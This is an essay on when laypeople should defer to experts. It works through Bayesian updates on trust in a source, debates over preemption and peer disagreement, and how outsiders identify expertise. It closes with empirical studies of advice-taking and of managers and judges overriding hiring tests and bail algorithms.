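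Christensen discusses Kelly's example of two peers who assess the same evidence, which supports a credence of 0.2. One peer, called Right, arrives at 0.2, and the other, called Wrong, arrives at 0.8. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that reason requires them to move equally far, since only Right read the evidence correctly.

Christensen replies that splitting the difference is the correct response to only one piece of evidence, a peer's disagreement. Wrong also had the original evidence, which should have put him at 0.2 from the beginning. He has responded properly to the disagreement but still holds an unreasonable belief. Right's 0.5 is reasonable because she assessed the original evidence correctly and then took account of new evidence that happened to be misleading.

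Right should doubt her reasoning even though it was perfectly good. Christensen compares her to a volunteer in a drug trial who has a 50 per cent chance of having taken a pill that makes people worse at algebra without their noticing. He should be much less confident than usual in his answer to an algebra problem, even if he took the placebo and his answer is correct. A bystander who knows about the trial can work through the problem herself and ignore the pill. Evidence that you may have made a mistake is a reason for you in particular to be careful, whether or not you made one.

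This is a good reply, because Right and Wrong both think they have reasoned well, so neither can use that belief to tell which of them should hold firm. Kelly's view wouldn't help the patient in any case, because he limits it to peers. He thinks it uncontroversial that we should give considerable weight to the opinion of someone who has more evidence or better judgement.

### How far trust should fall

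We can use probability theory to work out how a surprising claim should affect both our belief in the claim and our trust in its source, so we don't have to choose between believing the source and writing it off.

Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that a source is competent, meaning that it answers 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If it isn't competent, its answers are no better than coin flips. It now asserts something that you thought only 20 per cent likely. Imagine 1,000 such occasions:

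| Source | Claim | Occasions | Occasions on which the source asserts the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | True | 180 | 171 |
| Competent | False | 720 | 36 |
| Guessing | True | 20 | 10 |
| Guessing | False | 80 | 40 |

The source asserts the claim on 257 occasions. The claim is true on 181 of these, so your credence in it should rise from 20 to about 70 per cent. The same assertion should also lower your trust in the source's competence from 90 to about 81 per cent, because the source is competent on 207 of the 257 occasions.

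If the source asserts something you thought only 0.1 per cent likely, your credence in the claim should rise only to about 1 per cent, and your trust in the source should fall to about 48 per cent. On a million occasions when the source could assert such a claim, it would do so 95,810 times. The claim would be true on 905 of those 95,810 occasions, and the source would be competent on 45,810 of them.

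Both results come from Bayes' theorem:

Pr(*H* | *A*) = Pr(*A* | *H*) × Pr(*H*) / Pr(*A*)

Here *A* is the fact that the source made the assertion. To find your new credence in the claim, let *H* be the hypothesis that the claim is true. To find your new trust in the source, let *H* be the hypothesis that the source is competent. The same rule gives very different results for different starting credences:

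| Credence in the claim before | Credence after | Trust in the source after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 48% |
| 20% | 70% | 81% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 90% |
| 80% | 97% | 93% |

With these figures, a source loses some trust whenever it asserts something you thought less likely than not, and gains some whenever you thought the claim more likely than not. So there is no sharp line between ordinary disagreement and an outrageous claim. The figures probably understate how much trust an expert should lose for an absurd claim, since a doctor who is wrong one time in twenty is seldom *absurdly* wrong.

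The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) explains how you can rate someone highly and still disbelieve them on a particular point. Suppose you think Taylor is as likely as you are to judge correctly whether global warming is happening. You are very confident that it is, so you expect her to agree. But if she denied it, you would be 95 per cent confident that she was wrong. Because you already held this view before hearing her answer, you would not be changing your standards in response to it.

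These results are compatible with Elga's argument only if your starting credence doesn't depend on reasoning that is itself in doubt. Suppose you and a friend are each 90 per cent likely to be competent in the sense above, your errors are independent, and you give opposite answers to a question on which you had no earlier view. Your confidence that she is competent should fall to about 71 per cent, and so should your confidence that you are, because the disagreement is evidence that one of you is unreliable but not evidence about which one.

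In the patient's case, the result depends heavily on her starting credence. Before she hears from the cardiologist, she is 90 per cent sure that her heart is at fault. Suppose she is also 90 per cent sure that he is competent. When he tells her that her heart isn't the cause, her credence that he is right should rise from 10 per cent to about 51, and her trust in him should fall to about 72. If she had begun only 20 per cent sure that her heart was at fault, she would now be 97 per cent sure that it wasn't, and her trust in him would have risen to 93. Both calculations are correct, but her high credence that her heart was at fault came largely from fear and her father's death, so the cardiologist would lose some of her trust because she was frightened.

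Repeated disagreement can be a better reason to demote someone. Christensen imagines that you own an almanac that you have excellent reason to think is 98 per cent accurate. Ninety-nine per cent of other people's almanacs are just as good, but the rest are only 1 per cent accurate. You compare yours with a stranger's. If the questions are yes-or-no and the almanacs' errors are independent, one disagreement should reduce your confidence in your almanac's answer to about 60 per cent. After three disagreements in a row, you should be more than 99 per cent sure that the stranger's almanac is a bad one, and you can trust yours again on all three questions.

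You may draw this conclusion only because you had better reason to trust your almanac than the stranger's. But the patient has better reason to trust her cardiologist about hearts than herself, so if they disagreed about one heart question after another, she should become more doubtful about her own judgement.

### The doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills

Preemptionists seem unable to explain how even an absurd claim could discredit an authority. Lackey objects that if an authority's word replaces all your other reasons, you have none left for rejecting it. Zagzebski considers a doctor whose advice has always been sound, but who one day tells you, in Jäger's version, to take 4,000 pills a day. She agrees that you should refuse to believe him, and thinks you can stop regarding him as an authority because what he now believes is outrageous.

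Grundmann thinks Zagzebski isn't entitled to this answer, because medical reasons that the doctor's word has preempted have no weight left and so can't be grounds for rejecting his authority. Lackey also asks how the advice could even *seem* crazy to someone who had set her own reasons aside. Grundmann answers that preempted reasons can still make a claim feel false, just as a visual illusion persists after you learn that it is one.

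He therefore allows laypeople to demote an authority only on grounds from outside the authority's field, of which he gives three:

- **Other authorities disagree.** You would have heard of people taking 4,000 pills a day if doctors prescribed them, so other doctors presumably don't.
- **The claim involves a logical error.** You can reject a biologist's theory if it contradicts itself, even if you know no biology.
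- **The claim conflicts with another science.** If a weather forecaster predicts that it will rain potatoes, you can object that winds are unlikely to pick up things that grow underground.

Frances (2012), in *Discovering Disagreeing Epistemic Peers and Superiors*, gives an example of how other people's answers can count against an expert. Two hundred people add up a list of numbers, and you and 191 others get 540. Your best friend, who is much better at arithmetic than anyone else in the group, gets 530. Frances thinks you may remain almost as confident of 540 as you were, because your friend is much more likely to have made a mistake than 192 people are to have all made the same one.

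Grundmann's grounds are less helpful to people who can consult only one authority. He accepts that if the patient lived in an isolated community and knew nothing of what other doctors prescribe, she could be rational to believe that she should take 4,000 pills a day. He adds that with so much at stake, she might need a second opinion before believing or acting on this, but he thinks the same is true of ordinary medical advice. He also accepts that people in an isolated community should believe a trusted pastor who tells them that women are morally inferior to men, and he defends this by saying that rational beliefs can be false.

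They can, but these beliefs don't seem rational. The isolated patient may have seen neighbours fall ill after taking too much medicine. Grundmann would have her ignore this because it is evidence about medicine, which the doctor knows more about than she does. On the total evidence view, she could use it, and the calculation above shows how it could justify both rejecting the advice and trusting the doctor less.

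### True claims that sound absurd

Grundmann's strongest argument is that experts often say things that sound absurd but are true. One example is the Monty Hall puzzle. A car is behind one of three doors, and you pick a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers to let you switch to the third. Switching wins two times out of three, because your first choice has a one-in-three chance of being right, and whenever it is wrong, the car is behind the third door. Yet about 85 per cent of people stay with their first choice, and many think switching makes no difference.

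Suppose a rope fits tightly around the equator, and you add 12 metres to it. Most people expect the gap between the rope and the ground to be close to zero, but it would be 1.9 metres all the way round. Grundmann also mentions the twin towers of the World Trade Center, which took 14 to 16 seconds to collapse, while an object dropped from the top would have taken 9. Some people thought this proved a controlled demolition, but experts' simulations showed that this time was to be expected. If laypeople could dismiss experts for sounding absurd, they would reject these truths. Grundmann thinks a feeling of absurdity is an especially poor way to judge what experts say, because new discoveries often conflict with what laypeople already believe.

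This is a good argument against relying on the feeling alone, but Grundmann's three grounds can go wrong in the same way. He cites a consequence of Einstein's theory of relativity, that two events need not be either simultaneous or not. To a layperson, this sounds like a logical error, one of the grounds on which Grundmann would let her reject it. She would be mistaken, because the physicist means that whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on how the observer is moving. Today she can learn that other physicists agree, but she could have found few who did in 1905, when Einstein published the theory. If Grundmann replied that the agreement of physicists outweighs the apparent contradiction, he would have her weigh one ground against another, much as the total evidence view recommends.

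A more useful test is whether the layperson would have noticed a difference if the claim were true. If doctors prescribed 4,000 pills a day, she would probably have met someone who took them, so she has good reason to think the claim very unlikely. But her experience of clocks and trains would be the same whether or not Einstein was right, because the effects he described are far too small to notice at everyday speeds. That experience gives her no good reason to start with a credence of 0.1 per cent, or to trust physicists less when they contradict her. The reasoning about the towers went wrong in the same way, since few people have any idea how long a skyscraper should take to fall.

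But a layperson can't always answer this question, and she may be wrong about whether her starting credence is well founded. Hawthorne and Srinivasan, in *Disagreement Without Transparency* (2013), think this kind of problem affects any rule about disagreement. They consider the view that what you should do depends on who knows. If you know that the claim is false, you should keep your belief, and if you would gain knowledge by trusting the other person, you should trust them. But they argue that any condition, even one in our own minds, can be present without our being able to know it. You could therefore break the rule without being able to tell, and they doubt that any other rule would be fully satisfying.

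Suppose a student on an introductory logic course is sure that an argument is invalid. His instructor, in a hurry, tells him that it is valid and leaves without explaining. Grundmann, who gives this example, thinks the student should believe her. If deference depends on who in fact knows, he should believe her only if she does know. On that view, he should keep his belief if she has misread the argument and he has understood it, although he may be unable to tell the two situations apart. Independence is a principle he can follow. Without relying on his own view of the argument, he can see that instructors are right about such things far more often than beginners, so he should believe her. If he follows this principle, he will occasionally give up something he knew, but he will much more often correct a mistake.

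## How someone who knows less can tell who knows more

The logic student can defer to his instructor because he knows that instructors are right about arguments far more often than beginners. It isn't obvious how he could know this, since he can't check her past answers without already knowing the right ones. Plato raised the problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

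Hardwig thought a layperson's trust in experts has to be at least partly blind. Goldman (2001) is more hopeful in *Experts*. He compares the layperson to a juror who didn't see a crime and hears two witnesses contradict each other. The juror can still find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman identifies five possible sources of similar evidence about experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by others (including credentials), the experts' interests, and their track records.

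Goldman's layperson has to choose between two experts who disagree. The patient has an easier task, because she only has to compare her cardiologist with herself, not with other cardiologists. If cardiology is a real body of knowledge, his years of training make it very likely that he knows more about hearts than she does.

### Arguments and performance

Suppose the patient gets a second opinion from a doctor who says she needs an operation, and the two doctors argue about it in front of her. Some of their statements are *exoteric*, Goldman's word for statements that a layperson can check, such as how old her father was when he died. Many are *esoteric*, such as what a dip in her ECG means. She can't check these, and she can't easily judge how well they support either doctor's conclusion.

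She can still see whether each doctor can answer the other. If the cardiologist has a reply to everything the second doctor says, and the second doctor never has a reply to him, Goldman thinks she has some evidence that the cardiologist knows more. She would be inferring from his performance that he has more expertise, and then from his expertise that his conclusion is true.

But a crank can have an answer to everything too. Goldman admits that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that a confident manner is least trustworthy where people will pay a lot for it, as in courts where each side hires its own experts.

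### When agreement adds weight

The patient could instead ask how many other doctors agree with each of the two. Goldman warns against relying on the number alone. If a guru's thousand followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion, just as repeating a rumour doesn't make it more credible.

Suppose one doctor, *X*, believes a claim *H*, and a second doctor, *Y*, agrees. Goldman shows that the second opinion adds support only if *Y* is more likely to agree with *X* when *X* is right than when *X* is wrong:

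Pr(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is true) > Pr(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is false)

A second doctor's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first doctor when he is right than when he is wrong. The same condition determined whether the patient's own opinion added anything to her cardiologist's. Suppose the first doctor is right 90 per cent of the time. If the second endorses 80 per cent of his conclusions, right or wrong, her agreement leaves the chance that he is right at 90 per cent. If she endorses 95 per cent of his correct conclusions and only 40 per cent of his mistakes, her agreement raises it to about 96 per cent. She can be this selective without redoing all his work. Goldman allows that she might listen to his reasons, look for objections he had missed, and agree only after she had answered them.

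A small group can therefore outweigh a larger one. Suppose three doctors examine the patient separately and agree, but ten other doctors disagree with them. Nine of the ten merely repeat the tenth's opinion. If the three and the tenth are each right 80 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and nothing else favours either side, the probability that the three are right is about 94 per cent. For similar reasons, Goldman says he would not side with creationists against evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

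Outsiders can't easily tell how independent experts are of one another. Two cardiologists who have never met may have learned the same mistake from the same textbook. But according to Worsnip, Lackey replies to Goldman that it is implausible that experts show no independence at all, because they check some of each other's work and decide which of each other's views to pass on.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that an opinion can add something even when it depends on another person's opinion. Suppose most scientists have never analysed the climate data and trust the specialists who have. Their agreement still seems to count for something if they had good reasons for choosing whom to trust. This is right, but their agreement is best treated as evidence that the specialists are reliable, rather than as thousands of further opinions about the climate. A layperson who already knew exactly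 how reliable the specialists were would learn nothing more from it.

### Credentials and interests

Degrees and licences are appraisals too. Goldman says the people who award them certify that a trainee has mastered the methods, and accepts the facts, that the awarders themselves regard as basic to the field. A licence is therefore good evidence of expertise only if the field itself is sound. A college of iris diagnosis could give the patient's healer a diploma, which would show only that he reads irises as his teachers do. Goldman also cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of many mental health professionals was very much in doubt, although the profession highly valued credentials.

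A layperson can often discover an expert's interests more easily than his abilities. If only one of two experts has a reason to lie, and the layperson knows nothing else that favours either, Goldman thinks she should trust the other more. Interests can also distort what people sincerely believe. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

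These figures don't prove that the companies' researchers distorted their results, because companies may prefer to sponsor studies of drugs they already expect to do well. But nearly all company studies avoid unfavourable conclusions, so a reader learns less when one does.

A layperson will find it much harder to detect a bias that affects a whole field. For example, researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for funding may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence. Their agreement and appraisals of one another would then be misleading too, so three of Goldman's sources would be unreliable at once.

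In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. This is a reason not to assume that training makes people impartial, but it doesn't make experts and novices equally reliable, because a cardiologist and a patient may both be overconfident while the cardiologist can still read an ECG.

### Predictions that anyone can check

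Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence, and he explains how a layperson can check them. A statement can be esoteric at one time, meaning that laypeople can't check it, and exoteric, meaning that they can, at another. Suppose an astronomer in 2000 says there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone in 2000 can tell whether she is right, but on that day anybody in Santa Fe can find out by looking at the sky.

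If astronomers keep predicting eclipses correctly, other people can conclude that astronomers have some special way of knowing, even without understanding what it is. Luck is a poor explanation, because someone who guessed the day of a year's only eclipse would be right about once in 365 tries. A mechanic who gets a dead car to start passes a similar test, as does a doctor who picks the right drug out of tens of thousands.

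Laypeople can misread these results. If the patient's chest pain stops a week after the healer gives her a tea, she may credit him with a cure when the pain would have gone away anyway. Goldman's test is whether treated patients recover faster than untreated ones, which she can't learn from her own case. She may also hear only about his successes. Often nobody can check the record in time. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to look into an expert witness's past cases.

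Still, once the records of a few experts show that they know their subject, laypeople have reason to trust the many others whom those experts train or recommend. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen extends the point to whole fields. He can barely understand what an aeronautical engineer tells him, but he trusts the discipline because planes rarely crash, and so he trusts its licences. He can't test particle physics either, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that their reactors work.

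### Fields that outsiders cannot test

Some fields may offer no such test and have no links to a field that does. Nguyen calls them *cognitive islands*, and thinks morality and the appreciation of art are likely examples. There, you already need some expertise to recognise an expert. Someone with fairly good moral judgement may choose a good moral adviser, but a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose a bad one, who will make his judgement worse. He may then choose an even worse adviser. Nguyen calls this cycle a runaway echo chamber, and thinks people can fall into one without being lazy or dishonest.

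The philosopher Elijah Millgram, whom Nguyen discusses, thinks the difficulty affects every academic discipline, because only members of a discipline can apply its standards. His example is a university dean who has to approve hiring a professor. She can't judge the candidate's work, so she relies on the department. Even the department may just count publications, which leaves the judgement to specialists in a narrower field. Millgram also suggests that the mortgage crash happened partly because outsiders found high finance hard to check.

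Elizabeth Anderson is much more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012), she accepts that ordinary citizens can't assess complex scientific reasoning directly, but argues that they can assess whether trustworthy experts agree. She offers criteria and says that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the Web can easily apply them to global warming.

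Worsnip objects that Anderson's criteria rely largely on status, meaning the public marks of expertise. These marks won't persuade someone who thinks scientific institutions favour researchers who affirm climate change. Such a person can look up the same degrees and publications as everyone else and conclude that the institutions reward conformity.

Anderson and Millgram are partly answering different questions. Millgram is right that an outsider can rarely rank two specialists in the same field, but a layperson doesn't have to do that to find out whether the climate is warming. Anderson is right that a layperson can easily find out what most climate scientists believe. It is harder to show a suspicious person that the scientists' training gives them knowledge, especially since some of their predictions take decades to test. But Worsnip points out that a theory that the experts are biased,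 without evidence, isn't enough to justify ignoring them, and suggests that people who distrust experts should look just as critically at the sources they prefer.

### People taught in advance to distrust outsiders

Some people reject experts before hearing anything they have to say. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen distinguishes two ways a group can lose touch with outside opinion. In an *epistemic bubble*, members don't hear from outsiders, perhaps because they get their news from friends who think alike. In an *echo chamber*, members may hear from outsiders all the time, but they have learned not to trust them. To belong, a person must share certain core beliefs, including reasons for trusting insiders far more than everyone else.

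Supplying the missing information can resolve the unwitting disagreement that a bubble produces, but in an echo chamber it may make things worse. Suppose the healer tells the patient that cardiologists will say her heart is sound, because they want to keep people away from healers. When her cardiologist says that, she takes it as proof that the healer was right. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this technique "evidential preemption", which is unrelated to Zagzebski's preemption. The healer's prediction leads the patient to discount what the cardiologist says, and Nguyen adds that its success gives her some reason to trust the healer more.

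Nguyen seems too generous to the healer here. A successful prediction supports the person who made it only if it would have been less likely to come true had he been wrong. An astronomer who was guessing would probably have missed the eclipse. But if the healer is a fraud and the patient's heart is sound, an honest cardiologist will still tell her that it is sound. The prediction would come true whether or not the healer was honest, so it is no evidence of the healer's honesty.

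Nguyen's most striking example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory that leading American Democrats ran a child sex trafficking ring from a pizza restaurant. A believer named Edgar Welch entered the restaurant with an assault rifle to investigate, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Members of the online forum where the theory had spread concluded that he was a paid actor.

Nguyen thinks many such people reason quite well from what they already believe. Distrusting nearly all outsiders isn't always a mistake, since an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most of the people around him. Whether it is a mistake depends on whether the distrust has some support besides the word of the insiders who benefit from it. A member could also ask what an outsider would have to say or do to earn some trust. If nothing would count in the outsider's favour,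 the member learns nothing about him from his failure to earn it.

### Divided experts and experts outside their field

If the experts on a question are widely divided, a layperson usually can't tell which of them are right. Huemer thinks she should suspend judgement, and Worsnip adds that she shouldn't just follow the experts who already agree with her, which would be a clear case of motivated reasoning.

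Even when experts disagree with each other, however, they often all reject the layperson's view, which limits her freedom to keep it. If she puts the chance that a patient's heart is at fault at 90 per cent, while one cardiologist puts it at 5 and another at 30, she may not know which cardiologist to follow, but neither supports her in staying at 90.

She also has to check that the expert is speaking about his own subject. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for making judgements in a field where one lacks expertise. Worsnip applies it to scientists who claim special authority on questions of value, and warns that they may damage trust in their scientific expertise, because people resent experts who seem to preach.

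Bennett argues in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness* that laypeople face extra difficulties when experts ask them to follow a recommendation as well as believe a claim. For example, a patient may need to ask how far her cardiologist's advice depends on his own view of which risks are worth taking.

### Whether the public rejects scientists or only some of their claims

Many people reject what most experts believe about climate change and vaccines. They might think scientists are generally reliable but wrong on these points, or they might not think scientists are reliable at all.

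Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries and found that in most countries, most people trust scientists (*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*). The survey ran from November 2022 to August 2023, after the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the paper describing the dataset, *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*. Cologna and colleagues caution that even a small distrustful minority might affect how policymakers use scientific evidence.

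*How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* cites a finding that only 18 per cent of the world's population had *high* trust in scientists in 2018, and evidence that trust fell during the pandemic in countries including France, Italy and the United States. The 18 per cent figure is compatible with more favourable findings, since people can trust scientists without trusting them highly.

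Most public dissent probably looks more like disagreement than a general rejection of scientists' authority. But trust in scientists as a whole can hide distrust of particular kinds of scientist. Someone might trust the engineers who design aeroplanes but think that climate scientists are frauds. Others may trust climate scientists but disagree with them unknowingly, because they don't know what climate scientists believe.

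People can also withhold trust from scientists for different reasons, so it matters that the survey covered competence, integrity, benevolence and openness separately. Scientists lose their standing with someone who doubts either their competence or their integrity, but only doubting their competence means denying that they know more than she does. If she doubts their integrity, she may accept that they know more and suspect them of lying about it.

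The dataset covers both people's attitudes to climate change and their trust in scientists, so researchers could count how many people who doubt climate change still trust scientists. To tell who knowingly disagrees with climate scientists and who is unaware of their view, the researchers would also need to know what each person thinks climate scientists believe.

### When deference is reasonable

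Laypeople seldom have perfect evidence about who knows more, but they often have enough. It is reasonable for a layperson to adopt someone's belief about a question when she has good reason to think that:

- **The field produces knowledge.** Outsiders can check some of its results, or people in a field with checkable results rely on it.
- **He knows much more than she does about this question.** Knowing more about a neighbouring subject is not enough.
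- **He is telling her what he believes.** She also has no good evidence that an interest or prejudice has distorted his judgement.
- **Others who are equally well placed don't largely disagree with him.** Their opinions count for more if they reached them at least partly independently.
- **He has considered any important evidence she has.** If he hasn't, she should tell him about it before she decides whether to adopt his view.

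## Whether overriding a better judge improves accuracy

A patient who has good reason to defer to her cardiologist may still give her own impressions a little weight. Preemptionists expect her to be wrong more often than if she had just adopted his opinion. Defenders of the total evidence view think she could do better than he does alone, because she may know something he doesn't. Psychologists and economists have studied many people in her position, including students guessing dates, managers hiring staff and judges setting bail.

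This evidence can't settle the dispute by itself, because the total evidence view is about how people *should* weigh a better judge's opinion and could be correct even if most people do it badly. The evidence bears more directly on Huemer's doubt that ordinary people can use their own judgement without giving it too much weight.

### How far people move towards advice

In a typical advice-taking experiment, people estimate a number, see someone else's estimate and then give a final answer. In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004), Yaniv describes one with 30 students and 15 questions about historical dates, such as the year in which the Suez Canal opened. Suppose a student first says 1905, learns that an adviser said 1830, and settles on 1885. She has moved 20 of the 75 years towards the adviser, so she has given the advice a weight of about 0.27:

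weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The average weight in the experiment was also 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students gave the advice less than half the weight on average, although they earned a bonus for accurate answers. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) had already found that people discount advice in this way. Participants could tell good advice from poor, but they discounted both. The paper also found that people form opinions of advisers quickly, and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

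Yaniv's explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. This fits his finding that students who knew more history gave the advice less weight, since they could presumably think of more reasons for their own answers.

Even so, the students' average error fell from 56 years to 45 after they saw the advice. The advisers' own average error was about 50, so the students did better by combining the two estimates than they would have by relying on either alone. The total evidence view allows for this result. But the advisers were also students, so they were peers. Yaniv also calculated that giving the advice more weight would have improved the students' accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the exact weight matters little between peers.

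The weight matters more when the adviser is much better. Suppose the patient and her surgeon both estimate how many days she will need to recover from an operation. Her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 10 days and his is 5. Their errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low.

| Weight she gives his estimate | Typical error of her final estimate |
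|---|---|
| 0% | 10 days |
| 32% | 7.0 days |
| 48% | 5.7 days |
| 60% | 5.0 days |
| 80% | 4.5 days |
| 100% | 5.0 days |

She can be more accurate than the surgeon, but only if she moves her estimate more than 60 per cent of the way towards his. If she moves it less, she would do better to adopt his figure. Her own estimate helps less if they tend to err in the same direction. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, she could not improve on his figure at all.

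Two of the weights in the table come from experiments. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 39 per cent of the way towards the advice. The average was 32 per cent when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested good advice. Researchers often treat 50 per cent as rational, which is reasonable for peers, but *Context of advice* points out that someone who gives an expert's estimate only the same weight as her own is still discounting it.

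Bailey and colleagues also found that the description of the adviser independently predicted how much weight people gave the advice, but the advice's actual accuracy did not. People may therefore follow a bad adviser who has an impressive title or ignore a good one who doesn't. This is also a problem for preemptionists, because anyone who fully adopts an adviser's view has more to lose by choosing the wrong adviser.

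Averages can also hide how individuals behave. In Yaniv's experiment, people gave the advice a weight of about 0.3 or less in 58 per cent of their answers and 0.7 or more in 22 per cent. *Seeking advice* notes that people only sometimes combine their own estimates with advice, although averaging the two is usually the most successful strategy.

In another experiment, Yaniv tested whether people can tell when advice will help them. The computer generated the advice by adding a fixed number of years to each student's first answer or subtracting it, so that half the advice was in the direction of the truth and half was in the opposite direction. Students gave somewhat more weight to the helpful half. For example, those who knew more history gave advice that was far from their own answer a weight of 0.27 if it was helpful and 0.18 if it wasn't. The students' own knowledge therefore helped them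 somewhat, as we would expect on the total evidence view.

Other experiments support Huemer. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked people to estimate the calories in foods such as an orange, using other people's estimates. Participants who saw only the estimates, without knowing what the food was, were more accurate than those who knew the food and could form their own opinion. Those who knew the food had more information, but they relied on it so heavily that they would have done better without it.

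### One fact that the formula lacks

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a justified override in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but you learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't take broken legs into account, so you should predict that he will stay at home, however accurate the formula usually is.

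On a yes-or-no question, overriding a better judge pays only if, given that the two of you disagree and given everything else you know, you are more likely than not to be right:

Pr(you are right | you disagree, and your other evidence) > 0.5

If a question has more than two possible answers, your answer only has to be more likely to be right than the better judge's for overriding them to improve accuracy. Being right about most questions isn't enough. In the earlier example, the patient was right about 70 per cent of all the questions but in only 7 of her 34 disagreements with the cardiologist.

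Knowing something relevant that the judge doesn't is also not enough to make overriding it more accurate. Suppose the formula makes predictions for 1,000 evenings and is right about 900 of them. On 10 evenings it predicts that the professor will go out, but he has a broken leg and stays at home. If you override the formula only on those evenings, you will be right 910 times. Now suppose you also override it on 50 other evenings when it predicts that he will go out but he looks tired. He stays at home on 15 of these and goes out on 35, so you gain 15 correct answers, lose 35, and end up with 890. His tiredness is evidence, because he stays at home more often when he is tired, but it should only make you less confident that he will go out, not change your prediction.

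In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust wrote that clinicians who are free to override formulas seem to find too many exceptions. They thought clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding formulas less often, but nobody had studied this adequately.

The patient's pain on the stairs resembles the professor's tiredness, because her heart was probably still sound. A call from the laboratory saying it had mixed up her results would be more like a broken leg.

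### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, with green the most promising. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire anyone they liked. The main measure of success was how long new workers stayed, because the firms spent weeks training them and half of those whose jobs had ended had left within 99 days.

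After the test was introduced, new workers stayed about 25 per cent longer. Managers were still making the decisions, so this shows that they did better with the test than without it, but not that they did better than the test would have done alone.

Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. Their data after the test's introduction covered 445 managers and about 91,000 hires. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6 per cent less time, even when the managers worked at the same location and chose from similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they noticed something good that the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer.

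A manager might make more exceptions because her green applicants happen to be weak. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues compared people hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants whom the same manager passed over but later hired. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed in the job about 4 per cent longer than the yellow, though this estimate is imprecise. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12 per cent longer.

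At the firms that recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. This result also doesn't support the explanation that managers accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers.

The firms' data didn't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow after every green had turned her down would seem to have overruled the test. The result held up when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many greens as jobs, where managers were less likely to run out of greens. It seems safe to conclude that managers made too many exceptions, but not that they should have made none. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's judgement may be more useful in jobs that involve teamwork or complex tasks.

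### Judges who overrule a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared the decisions of 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city with those of an algorithm working alone. The judges decided which defendants to release before trial. By law, they may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning failure to appear in court or arrest for a new crime. The algorithm gave them risk scores and recommended release or detention. They overrode it in 12 per cent of the cases where it recommended release and 54 per cent of those where it recommended detention, or 18 per cent overall.

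A judge may override the algorithm only because she prefers to release more people. To control for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, starting with those it ranked as lowest risk. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did would match its results, however lenient she was.

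Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if the judge had released him. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues could therefore use the behavior of defendants released by more lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

Across 37,855 cases, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

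Judges in the two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, whereas the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain other defendants who seemed low-risk.

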